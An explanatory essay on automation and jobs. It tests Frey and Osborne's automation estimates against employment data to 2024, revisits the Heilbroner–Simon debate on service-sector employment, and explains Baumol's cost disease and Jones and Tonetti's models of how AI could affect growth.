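Other researchers adapted the method to surveys of individual workers and got much lower figures. A group at Mannheim estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at risk, and the OECD estimated 14 percent across its member countries. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected that the Mannheim model took account of a worker's sex, education and income, which implies that a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi is less at risk from driverless cars than a man who has driven one for decades. The objection is good, but it does not show that their own estimate of 47 percent is right. Employment figures are a better test of all three estimates.

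### What happened to the occupations they named

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with employment in about 700 occupations from 2013 to 2018. High-risk occupations grew by about 7 percent and the others by about 11 percent, a gap that chance could easily have produced. The relationship was clearer when they used the exact probabilities instead of the cut-off. An occupation with a probability of 100 percent grew about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of zero. The probabilities therefore contained some information, but most of it disappeared once Coelli and Borland also accounted for whether the work was routine. Because the period was short and one of general growth, the comparison tests the ranking of occupations better than the predicted total.

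The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples. They accounted for about a fifth of all American jobs. Between 2008 and 2018 their employment grew by 7.5 percent, slightly more than the 6.6 percent for all jobs. Employment grew by 13.9 percent in the occupations that only the newest robots and AI were likely to affect, and by 2.7 percent in those that older computers had already been changing.

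The Bureau also calculated that an occupation would have to shrink by about a quarter each decade to lose 47 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Only about 15 percent of occupations, which had 9 percent of the jobs in 1999, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. This is a good answer to people who expected half of all jobs to vanish, though Frey and Osborne had estimated how many jobs machines could do, not how many would disappear.

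The Bureau's own forecasters underestimated job losses in some of the same occupations. They expected the number of telemarketers to fall by 11 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 51 percent. They expected the number of programmers to fall by 3 percent, and it fell by 41 percent.

In 2026 Broady and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago extended the test to 2024. The table compares their figures with the Bureau's for eight occupations in both studies.

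| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Employment, 2008–18 | Employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% | −51% |
| Counter and rental clerks | 97% | −3% | −3% |
| Forklift and industrial tractor operators | 93% | +1% | +28% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 69% | 0% | −8% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | +30% | +29% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +32% | −7% |
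| Interpreters and translators | 38% | +49% | −9% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 7% | −28% | −6% |

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast did best on telemarketers, though a national do-not-call list and caller ID also reduced those jobs. One of its worst predictions was for forklift drivers. Frey and Osborne called forklifts "imminently automatable", but eleven years later online retailers' warehouses employed far more people to drive them. Their classifier looked only at tasks, so it could not predict job losses from other causes. They rated reporters at almost no risk, but more than a quarter of reporters' jobs disappeared in ten years, mainly because advertisers had moved to the internet.

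The number of translators rose by half while machine translation was improving but still clumsy, then fell once it had become good. The timing is consistent with automation causing the decline, although the pandemic also occurred in the later period.

Across the 70 occupations that Broady and colleagues could match, those at high risk of automation shrank by 3 percent on average, medium-risk ones shrank by 6 percent, and low-risk ones grew by 8 percent. These are simple averages, in which small occupations count as much as large ones. Fashion models, with a 98 percent probability of automation, grew by 131 percent. Without them, the high-risk group would have shrunk by about 6 percent, the same as the medium-risk group. Without prosthodontists, the dentists who make crowns and dentures, the low-risk group would have grown by about 5 percent instead of 8.

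Average pay rose by 26 percent in the high-risk group, 21 percent in the medium-risk group and 22 percent in the low-risk group. Consumer prices rose by about 23 percent over the same five years, so real pay barely changed in any group.

Broady and colleagues also looked at exposure to newer AI, using scores that Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. The 38 most exposed occupations they could match, such as writers, programmers and sales representatives, added about 336,000 jobs between 2019 and 2024, or 4 percent. Employment in the 35 least exposed fell by about 1 percent. Total American employment grew by about 5 percent, so the most exposed occupations did slightly worse than average. They also lost some jobs in the last year of the data. Because the data end in 2024, they miss most of the period in which firms have used capable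 AI.

### "Wasn't even a prediction"

Osborne and Frey complained in 2018 that people had read their estimate as predicting an employment apocalypse. They had estimated what share of existing jobs could be automated, as one might have done for farm work in 1900. They wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and "said nothing about the pace" of automation.

In the limitations section of their 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate. They listed wages, regulation and public resistance as factors they had left out. Readers who took 47 percent of jobs at risk to mean 47 percent unemployment overlooked these limitations.

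Frey and Osborne did make predictions about the pace of automation in the same paper, though hedged ones. They suggested that machines could take over the high-risk jobs over "perhaps a decade or two". They described their scale of probabilities as "a rough timeline", with computers likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon". They expected one wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a plateau, and later a second wave in creative and social work. They also wrote that truck driving and legal writing would "soon be automated".

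The forecast covers a decade or two from 2013, so its total can't be judged until 2033. Some of the individual judgements already look poor. The workshop concluded that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all the work of a dishwasher or a sewing-machine operator. Thirteen years later, clearing a messy restaurant kitchen and feeding limp cloth through a machine were still hard for robots.

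The predicted order of the two waves has also proved wrong. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90 percent probability of automation and writers 4 percent. On Microsoft's scale, where a higher score means that Copilot can help with more of the work, writers scored 0.45 and roofers 0.01. Machines became useful for creative work before they could do physical work such as carrying shingles up a ladder. Broady and colleagues also cite a study in which language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56 percent, though choosing the right answer about an upset colleague is easier than calming one down.

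In 2018, Osborne and Frey cited Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as evidence that their method worked. Their classifier had labeled waiters' work as automatable, although the people at the workshop had thought it was not. Eatsa closed its last restaurants the following year. Langlois had already noted that the automat, a restaurant where customers took their food from coin-operated compartments, had failed to replace waiters in the 1950s. More than two million Americans still waited on tables in 2023.

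### The simpler rule

A routine task follows rules explicit enough to write down as a program. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in 2003 that computers replace people in such tasks and make other skilled workers more productive. Osborne and Frey credit the idea to earlier work by Simon and to government case studies from 1960, in which just over 80 percent of the office workers affected by a new computer had routine jobs such as filing, posting and checking records.

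Coelli and Borland sorted jobs into routine and non-routine, and into mental and manual. Without a classifier, this sorting predicted employment growth from 2013 to 2018 better than Frey and Osborne's 47 percent study did. Employment in routine mental jobs, such as clerks and cashiers, grew by about 1 percent, while each of the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for these groups, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added almost nothing to the prediction. The two methods largely agreed, since 81 percent of routine mental jobs were in Frey and Osborne's high-risk category.

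However, routine manual jobs grew as fast as non-routine ones, contrary to what the rule predicts. This is partly because Coelli and Borland assigned whole occupational groups to one category or the other, which put taxi and bus drivers among the routine manual workers. Yet Levy and Murnane had used driving as their best example of work that nobody could reduce to rules. The rule is about tasks, so it becomes less precise when researchers apply it to whole occupations, and the result of any test depends partly on how they classify those occupations.

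The rule also doesn't predict when computers will take over routine work. Bookkeeping was among the most routine office work, yet the number of bookkeepers doubled in the twenty years after Simon's example. The rule identified the kind of work that computers would take over, but employment depended on how much of that work there was and what else the same people did.

Frey and Osborne's main objection to the routine rule was that it would stop working once machines could learn from examples. Machines did learn to do more kinds of work this way, but the effect on jobs came later than they expected. Between 2019 and 2024, many of the steepest declines in Broady and colleagues' figures were still in routine office work. Employment of switchboard operators fell by 47 percent and of statistical assistants by 40 percent. Employment of public relations specialists grew by 15 percent and of management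 analysts by 26 percent, although both spend much of their time on the kind of writing that Copilot does well. The first employment figures that clearly break the pattern are recent ones showing that workers in their early twenties have lost ground in AI-exposed jobs, such as programming, that the routine rule had classed as safe.

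## Could services go on absorbing workers who left farms and factories?

In 1966 the economist Robert Heilbroner thought Americans displaced by machines would eventually run out of other occupations to move into, because most of the remaining jobs were in services, which were starting to use machines too. Other writers have since repeated the argument. In 2011 the economist Brian Arthur, whom Akst quotes, described how people had moved from farms to factories and then to services, and warned that "this last repository of jobs is shrinking".

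### Heilbroner against Simon

Heilbroner made the case in a review of Herbert Simon's *The Shape of Automation*. He restated it in The New York Review of Books that May, after Simon wrote in to object:

1. Machines had freed workers from producing food and goods.
2. Those workers found jobs in services for two reasons: people wanted more services as they grew richer, and machines had been slow to enter service work.
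3. Machines were now about to enter services and push people out again.
4. People might move into still other services, and nobody could rule that out. But Heilbroner's guess was that machines would displace workers from services as effectively as they had from farms and factories.
5. That would leave government jobs and other work outside the market, or less work for everyone through shorter hours and earlier retirement.

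He expected this to happen even if people never ran out of things to buy, and sooner if they did. But he didn't expect it soon. He wrote that the world would not be radically changed by the time children then in Head Start, a new preschool programme for poor families, went to college, which would be around 1980. He gave no date by which machines would have emptied the service sector, so his forecast can't be checked against a deadline.

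Simon agreed that machines had displaced workers from farming and manufacturing, but pointed out that these workers had not been forced out of the labour market. After half a century of technological change at nearly the pace of his own day, unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He took this as evidence that economic institutions, not technology, determined how many people had jobs.

Simon couldn't reply that machines would stay out of services, because he believed computers would be able to do anything a person can. Gray (1970), who reviewed the book for a student newspaper, reported that Simon called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative.

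Heilbroner's conclusion depends on his fourth step, which he called a guess. Even if the first three steps are all true, displaced office workers could still become nurses. Simon's evidence was that displaced workers had always found other jobs, but Leontief's imaginary commission of 1907 could have said the same about horses. Simon also had a theory that markets would adjust, but they can do so by cutting wages, even below what people can live on.

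### Where the workers went

The economist Victor Fuchs was studying services at the National Bureau of Economic Research while Heilbroner and Simon argued. In *The first service economy*, Fuchs (1966) reported that the United States had become the first country where more than half of workers did not produce food, clothing, houses, cars or other tangible goods. The date of this change depends on how services are defined. Fuchs left out transport, communications and utilities, which put the date just after 1956. If they are included, more than half of workers were already in services by 1947.

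The 1965 figures below come from Fuchs (1968), *The Growing Importance of Service Employment*. The 1900 figures combine his estimates with those Lebergott (1966) made from old censuses in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*. The 2025 figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, regrouped to fit Fuchs's definition of services.

| Share of employment | 1900 | 1965 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
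| Farming | 35–40% | 6% | about 1% |
| Manufacturing | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| Services | 24–32% | 55% | about 75% |

The rest worked in mining, construction, transport, communications and utilities, or, in 2025, for themselves.

By 1966 machines had pushed workers out of farms but not out of factories, although Heilbroner and Simon agreed that they had done both. Between 1929 and 1965 farming's share of employment fell by 14 percentage points and services' share rose by the same amount. Industry, which Fuchs defined as manufacturing, mining, construction, transport and utilities, had a 40 percent share in both years. Factories bought a great many machines over that period, yet ended it with almost eight million more workers. So if machines had displaced workers from services only "as effectively" as they had from manufacturing up to then, services would have gone on hiring.

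Services grew mostly through government and the professions. General government, including the armed forces, went from 2.8 million workers in 1929 to 11 million in 1965, and supplied about two-fifths of the new service jobs after 1947. Part of Heilbroner's fifth step, public jobs for people the market did not need, was therefore already under way. But this step went no further, and governments employed about 14 percent of American workers in 2025, roughly the same share as in 1965 without the armed forces. Most service jobs added since 1965 have been with private employers, though public money pays for many of them, especially in health care.

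### Did demand pull people into services?

Heilbroner had given two reasons why displaced workers went into services, and Fuchs's figures favour the second. Services' share of the country's output had barely changed since 1929, although their share of workers had risen by 14 percentage points. Fuchs also estimated that when a family's total spending rose by 10 percent, its spending on services rose by about 11 percent and its spending on goods by about 9 percent, a real but small difference. Services needed a growing share of the workforce mainly because their output per worker grew slowly.

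Little of the growth in service jobs between 1947 and 1958 came from relabelling, as when a factory stops employing its own accountants and hires an accounting firm. Fuchs found that extra purchases of services by farms and industry accounted for about 400,000 of the 6.8 million service jobs added, or 6 percent.

His result supports part of Heilbroner's argument. If services took in workers mainly because machines were slow to arrive there, they would stop doing so once machines arrived everywhere. But the argument also depended on demand. If output per worker grew equally fast in every sector, no sector would have to lose workers to another, and the number of jobs would depend on whether people bought the extra output. Workers would need to move to a new sector only if some sectors automated faster than demand for their products grew, as farms did.

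### The letter from New Hampshire

Newton Tolman, a reader in Marlboro, New Hampshire, complained in a letter in the same issue that economists ignored education, which he compared to analysing a car company without its truck division. He asked what share of employed Americans worked full-time in schools and colleges, and what share would in 1975. Heilbroner answered that the share was roughly 2 percent in 1960 and would be "perhaps 3-4 per cent in 1975".

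Heilbroner seems to have counted only teachers, who made up 2.5 percent of the labour force in 1960 by Lebergott's estimate. His forecast was good for teachers, since American schools and colleges had about 3.1 million of them in 1975, or 3.6 percent of employed people. But Tolman had asked about everyone who worked there, including administrators, clerks and maintenance staff. All staff together already made up about 5 percent in 1960 and about 8 percent in 1975, twice the top of Heilbroner's range.

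Tolman was right that education mattered. Fuchs (1965) noted in *The Growing Importance of the Service Industries* that education added more jobs between 1950 and 1960 than the primary metal industries, such as steel, had in total. Tolman did not foresee that this growth would slow when the baby-boom children left school. Education's share of employment has changed little since 1975.

Health care then absorbed a large share of these workers. It employed about 4 percent of American workers in 1960. In 2025, private health care and social assistance, a somewhat broader category that includes child care, employed 13.7 percent. That category had added 4.7 million jobs in ten years, more than a quarter of all new jobs in the country. People were living longer, and public insurance for the old and the poor, which began in 1966, paid many of the bills. Much of the work was also washing, lifting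 and examining people, which no machine could do.

Some of the growth in service jobs came from work that families had previously done without pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report on the American Workforce* gives the share of working-age women in the labour market as 19 percent in 1900 and 60 percent in 1999. Households with two earners began to pay other people to look after children, cook meals and care for elderly parents. In 1966 most of this work was not in the employment statistics, so Heilbroner had no reason to count it as a source of jobs for displaced workers.

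### Computers in the office

Heilbroner's third step was correct. In a 1965 essay that Akst quotes, he expected machines to take over skills such as office workers' sorting, filing, checking and calculating next. Computers now do most of each.

Office workers nevertheless became more numerous. By Fuchs's figures, the United States had 9.6 million clerical workers in 1960, about 15 percent of the labour force. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) imply almost 19 million office and administrative support jobs in 2025, about 11 percent of the total. The categories do not match exactly, but the number of clerks roughly doubled while their share fell by about a quarter. Much as with bookkeepers, the number grew because there were more records to keep and clerks did more than file them.

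The Bureau projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,000 jobs by 2035, the most of any large occupational group, partly because of AI. That is a 4 percent decline in ten years, which is slow for an occupation that Heilbroner thought was in danger in 1965. The loss may well be larger, because the Bureau says it adjusts for AI conservatively, and it has badly underestimated past losses among programmers and telemarketers.

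### Jobs that had no name in 1940

People also moved into kinds of work that were new, or that had been too rare to classify. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) is the best attempt so far to count them. The Census Bureau asks people to describe their jobs in their own words, and its clerks look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 job titles. When an unfamiliar title keeps turning up, managers decide whether to add it. Autor and his colleagues compared the index from one decade to the next, discarded rewordings of old titles, and kept the titles that seemed to describe new work. The additions include "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

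An estimated 60 percent or so of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's list since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. The estimate is rough because the Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. Individual records from 1940 showed that occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers holding them, but the increase was smaller than the method assumes, so 60 percent may be too high. New titles also do not always mean new work. Restaurants employed sommeliers long before that title was added in 2010.

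The more useful part of the study explains where new titles appear. Autor and colleagues compared the text of every American patent from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers perform. They treated patents resembling the description of what an occupation produces as likely to help its workers, and patents resembling the description of its tasks as likely to replace them. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched what is produced by the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the tasks of mail handlers.

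New job titles appeared in occupations with many patents for technology that helped workers, and employment there grew. Occupations with many patents for technology that replaced tasks gained no new titles, and employment there fell. The two kinds of patents often affected the same occupations, which makes their effects harder to tell apart, but the results were still opposite. They also held when the analysis was limited to patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations were simply attracting inventors.

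Simon was therefore right to expect new work, but he gave no reason why it should always arrive in time. Autor and colleagues found that inventions that replaced workers' tasks had reduced employment more since 1980 than before, while the gains from inventions that helped workers had not grown to match. They warned that their measures are too imprecise to settle this. Until 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has mostly gone to well-paid professionals, while people without college degrees have found it mainly in low-paid personal and health services.

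### Machines or imports?

Manufacturing employed a little over 17 million Americans in 2000, about as many as the 18 million in 1965, but they were a much smaller share of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major industry sector* (2012), jobs in manufacturing, mining and construction together fell from 24.6 million in 2000 to 17.7 million in 2010. Most of those losses were in factories. Since 2015 the number of factory jobs has stayed between 12 and 13 million.

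The timing of American factory job losses in the 2000s points to imports. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and nobody has identified a new machine that spread through American factories in the same few years. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three other economists estimated that Chinese imports cost the United States 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. But only about one million of those were in manufacturing, which lost almost six million jobs over the period. The rest of the manufacturing loss came from two recessions, imports from other countries and machines, and no one has convincingly separated their effects. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that industrial robots had eliminated several hundred thousand jobs by 2007, but robots are only one kind of machine. Firms also automate in response to cheap imports, so some losses have both causes.

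Most of the decline in manufacturing's share of American employment over sixty years came from factories raising output per worker faster than people wanted more goods, though imports explain a good part of the sudden loss after 2000. In 2024 Americans bought about $1.2 trillion more goods from abroad than they sold there, and American factories added about $2.9 trillion of value. Making those extra goods at home, with the same number of workers per dollar, would take about 40 percent more factory workers, or some five million people, and would raise manufacturing's share of employment from 7 percent to about 10. Clothes and toys need more workers per dollar than chemicals do, but even twice as many extra workers would bring the share only to about 13 percent, half of what it was in 1965. The share has also fallen steeply in Germany and Japan, which for most of those sixty years sold more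 goods abroad than they bought.

Autor and colleagues found that fewer new job titles appeared in occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports, so workers there lost existing jobs and also missed out on some of the new ones that might have replaced them.

Services did not absorb everyone who left the factories. Akst cites an estimate by Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent among those who had not finished high school. Simon's claim that displaced workers stay in the labour market held for the workforce as a whole, because women and younger people filled the new service jobs, but many of the men who lost factory jobs left the labour force for good.

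### Every service at once

Machines have so far reached one part of the economy at a time. Tractors replaced many farm workers while factories and schools were hiring, and computers slowed the growth of clerical work while hospitals were hiring. Heilbroner's argument would hold if machines spread to every service at about the same time, because no large group of employers would then still need many more people.

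Two further conditions would have to hold. The machines would have to do nearly all of the work, since a nurse who can treat twice as many patients with their help may keep her job if people want twice as much treatment. They would also have to learn new work as quickly as people do. Until now, occupations created by a new technology, such as solar electrician, have needed people because no machine could do them yet. A machine that could learn any new job in a few days would take such jobs before anyone trained for them.

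AI comes closer to this than any earlier technology, because the same model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer. By late 2026 it had reached most office work at once, which computers in Heilbroner's day could not do, but it had not reached work that involves moving and handling people. The Bureau expects private health care and social assistance to supply 37 percent of all new American jobs by 2035. The largest gain in any single industry, 625,000 jobs, would be in services for elderly and disabled people, with many of the jobs in clients' homes. Home carers need few formal qualifications, but their work is physical and varied, and the rooms they work in are not set up for machines. Heilbroner's guess would get its first real test if robots learned to do this work while AI was still reducing office jobs.

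## Does a sector that automates grow or shrink as a share of the economy?

Sectors that automated in the past have often shrunk as a share of the economy. People who expect machines to take over often picture the automated part growing until little else is left. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee foresaw almost unlimited output from machines that needed little human help. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, described a newer version in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, in which AI's share of income goes to 100 percent and workers' share to zero. He doubted it because of what had happened to sectors that automated earlier.

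Farming is the clearest case of a sector that shrank as a share of the economy as it automated. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, productivity on American farms, counting machinery as well as labour, grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with 1.2 percent in private business as a whole. Yet farming's share of the country's output fell from about 7 percent to about 1 percent.

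### Smith's pay and the horn quintet

Frederik Pohl explained part of this in a 1966 editorial, reprinted in The Past Presented. In it, Smith, whose job has not been automated, wants the same pay as his neighbour Jones. Pohl thought New York's subway workers were right to want this, and their managers were also right that it would make the subway ridiculously expensive to run. The workers got their raise, but they drove no more trains per hour than before, so each ride cost more in wages. The fare rose twentyfold, from 15 cents when Pohl wrote to $3 in 2026, while consumer prices rose roughly tenfold.

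A year later, the Princeton economist William Baumol worked out the general case in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He sorted activities by whether labour is a means of making the product or is the product itself. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In a classroom or a concert hall, the labour is what the customer is paying for. Five musicians playing a half-hour horn quintet put in two and a half hours of work, and the audience would object if they played it faster to save time.

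In Baumol's model, output per hour grows steadily in one sector and stays constant in the other. Wages rise together in both, because a sector whose pay falls far behind eventually loses its workers. Suppose wages and factory productivity both grow by 2 percent a year. The labour cost of an air conditioner then stays the same, while the labour cost of a concert rises by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. This increase, called cost disease, occurs even if the orchestra is well run.

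How the two sectors' sizes change depends on what people buy, and Baumol worked through two possibilities. If people keep dividing their spending between the sectors in the same proportions, they buy fewer and fewer concerts for each air conditioner. If they keep buying the same mix of concerts and air conditioners, a growing share of the workforce has to play music. In the second case, if half the workers start in each sector and factory productivity grows by 2 percent a year, the sector that does not improve employs 73 percent of workers after 50 years and 88 percent after 100. The economy's growth slows from 1 percent a year to about 0.5 percent and then 0.2 percent.

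Much of what Baumol predicted came true. Manufacturing made up about a quarter of American output in the mid-1960s and about a tenth by 2024. Health care rose from 5 percent of output in 1960 to about 18 percent, though cost disease was not the only reason. Baumol also told mayors that city budgets would keep rising even without waste or corruption, and budgets did keep rising.

Baumol wrongly expected retailing to absorb an ever larger share of society's resources, because he thought a sector's technology largely determined whether its productivity could grow. But from 1987 to 2017 retail productivity grew by 1.7 percent a year on Jones and Tonetti's figures, the same rate as in car making. A sector's productivity can grow slowly for decades and then speed up. Economic growth has not faded away either. It slowed after 1973, but American income per person has still grown by roughly 2 percent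 a year over the long run.

*Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review, discusses two further complications. There is no good way to measure the output of a hospital or a school, so some of the apparent stagnation may reflect measurement error. Firms also sell many services to other firms. When an accounting practice improves, it lowers the costs of every factory that uses it, so workers moving into accounting need not slow the economy.

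### What the price does to the share

Baumol's two possibilities are points on a scale. Economists measure how easily buyers replace one thing with another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). If good A becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to good B, people buy about σ percent more of A relative to B. Spending is price times quantity, so if spending on the two goods was equal at the start, and each price is measured against its starting level,

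spending on A ÷ spending on B = (price of A ÷ price of B)^(1 − σ)

Suppose automation cuts the price of A to a hundredth of its original level while the price of B stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, for example, the ratio of spending on A to spending on B is 0.01 to the power 0.5, or 0.1. A's share of spending is then 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent.

| σ | Purchases of A relative to B | A's share of spending (50% before) | How much more the same income buys |
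|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 9% | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 99% | 50 times |

People who expected the automated sector to become nearly the whole economy were assuming, usually without noticing, that σ, the elasticity of substitution between that sector's output and other goods and services, is above 1. If σ is below 1, the sector's share of the economy shrinks as automation raises its productivity relative to other sectors.

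The last column matters as much as the share. When σ is 0, people buy the same basket as before, but it now costs $50.50 instead of $100. They spend almost nothing on the automated good, and its lower price has made them about twice as rich. A small final share therefore doesn't mean that automation achieved little.

Sectors sometimes grow when they automate, especially young ones. The price of a Model T Ford fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s, while yearly sales rose from about ten thousand to nearly two million, so Americans spent some sixty times as much on them. Cheap credit and better roads also raised sales. But demand tends to respond less to price as a market fills up, because families that already own a car have less reason to buy another.

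The formula also leaves out the effect of rising incomes. Baumol thought costs would turn fine restaurants into a small luxury trade. Some did become luxuries, but Americans as a whole became rich enough to spend more on eating out than on food at home.

### Computers everywhere, for less money

Computers challenge the view that a sector that automates must grow as a share of the economy. According to Jones's (2026) slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a machine from the early 1970s. Firms and households now use computers for almost everything.

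Jones and Tonetti calculated the share of American private business income that in effect goes to the owners of information technology for its use. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0 percent. In his 2025 talk, Jones gave the figure as a share of GDP, which fell from about 3 percent to 2. The quantity of computing grew enormously, but the share fell because the price fell faster.

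This is good evidence that σ is below 1 for computing. But with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would have cut a share of 4.3 percent to about 0.9 percent. Computing has almost certainly become more than ten times cheaper since 2000, yet its share is still 3 percent. Something else held the share up, probably the new uses people kept finding for computers, such as navigation, video and payments.

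Automation can lower or raise capital's share of income. The share falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap, and rises when machines take over tasks that people used to do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that the second effect can be larger, so that capital's share grows even when tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In American private business the two effects have nearly cancelled out over the long run, with capital's share at 35 percent in 1950, 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023.

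### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti used the same two forces to ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms use a person or a machine for each one, whichever is cheaper. A *weak link* is a task that holds back everything that depends on it. The usual example is the rubber O-ring seal that failed in the cold in 1986 and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although the rest of the shuttle was working.

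They needed to know when machines had taken over each task, but no such statistics exist, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how much of that work machines did in each decade. Based on its answers, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths by 2023.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch, because a firm replaces a worker when the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and people barely do. A graduate in 2026 is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix by hand than one in 1950. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

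They then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task that people were still doing in 1950. Productivity, counting both labour and capital, would have grown about 1.0 percentage point a year more slowly. It grew by 1.2 percent a year, so 87 percent of that growth depended on moving more tasks to machines. Income per person grew faster, at about 2 percent a year, partly because each worker had more equipment, so one point is roughly half of income growth. This is probably why *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, credits automation with "around half" of past growth.

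The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of how quickly tasks moved to machines. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that relying on ChatGPT was the "weak link" in their results. They reported in March that if tasks had moved at only half the pace ChatGPT suggested, the machines' advantage over people would drop from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, but they gave no figure for the lost growth in that case. The lost share also depends on σ. It is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, and a share above 100 percent would mean that productivity fell.

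The general conclusion is more believable than the numbers. If machines had become infinitely good at the tasks they did in 1950 but had taken on no new ones, people would still be typing letters by hand and looking up prices in catalogues, and the time these jobs took would have limited how much the rest of the economy could produce.

### How much would free software be worth?

Some economists infer from all this that AI can't speed up growth very much. Jones and Tonetti give the inference a formula. Suppose that tasks which now make up a share *s* of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

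(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, the figure in Jones's slides, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. The slides also include a case where the automated share is a third of GDP, which is half of everything paid to labour and a rough guess for all cognitive work. With σ at 0.3, the one-time gain is 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Jones's published essay gets the same 19 percent from automating half of all inputs, which is what the formula gives if σ is 0.2.

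The assumption that nothing else changes is strong, because it leaves the displaced people and their equipment idle. If both could move into the remaining work and be equally useful there, the other two-thirds of the economy would have 50 percent more labor and equipment, and the gain would be about 78 percent instead of 19. Many programmers would be less useful as electricians, so the actual gain should be somewhere in between. For software alone, the correction is only about two percentage points, from about 1 percent to 3.

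Even with the correction, the argument holds for the cases it covers. If the tasks are hard to replace and only those tasks become cheaper, their share of spending *before* automation limits how much the economy can gain. Making hairdressing free, for example, would make people only slightly richer, because they spend little on it.

The argument becomes a fallacy when people shorten it to "this sector is small, so automating it hardly matters". A sector may be small because automation has already made its product cheap, as in farming. The gain was enormous, but it now shows up as spending on other things. A small sector can also be essential. Farms produce 1 percent of American output, and if they stopped, the other 99 percent would stop within weeks. Jones similarly argues that when an economy depends on its weakest link, someone who uses AI to break one link, such as the banking system,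 can do damage far beyond that link's share of GDP.

A sector's present share is also a bad guide to its importance if its product spreads. The 2 percent for software covers only what software does now, not the work of the lawyers, clerks and drivers whose tasks it might take over. In Jones and Tonetti's history, that kind of spread produced most of the growth. Similarly, research takes up only a few percent of American output, but better ideas can raise productivity in every other sector, so automating research could have an effect far out of proportion to its size.

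Forecasts for AI depend on how many tasks the forecaster counts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that about 4.6 percent of tasks would be worth automating with AI within ten years, at an average saving of about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points a *year*. They disagreed about the inputs, not the multiplication, and Acemoglu chose his when AI could do much less than it could by the end of 2026.

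### Could the weak links disappear quickly?

Jones does not think growth must stay slow. In the second half of their paper, he and Tonetti simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

In the slow simulation, machines improve as fast as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by about 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the fast simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must keep doing some essential tasks. An infinite income means the model has broken down, since no economy has infinite energy or land.

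Jones and Tonetti treat the two as extremes. The fast one already looks too high, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the rate at which American income per person grew between 2022 and 2025. Growth could still speed up later.

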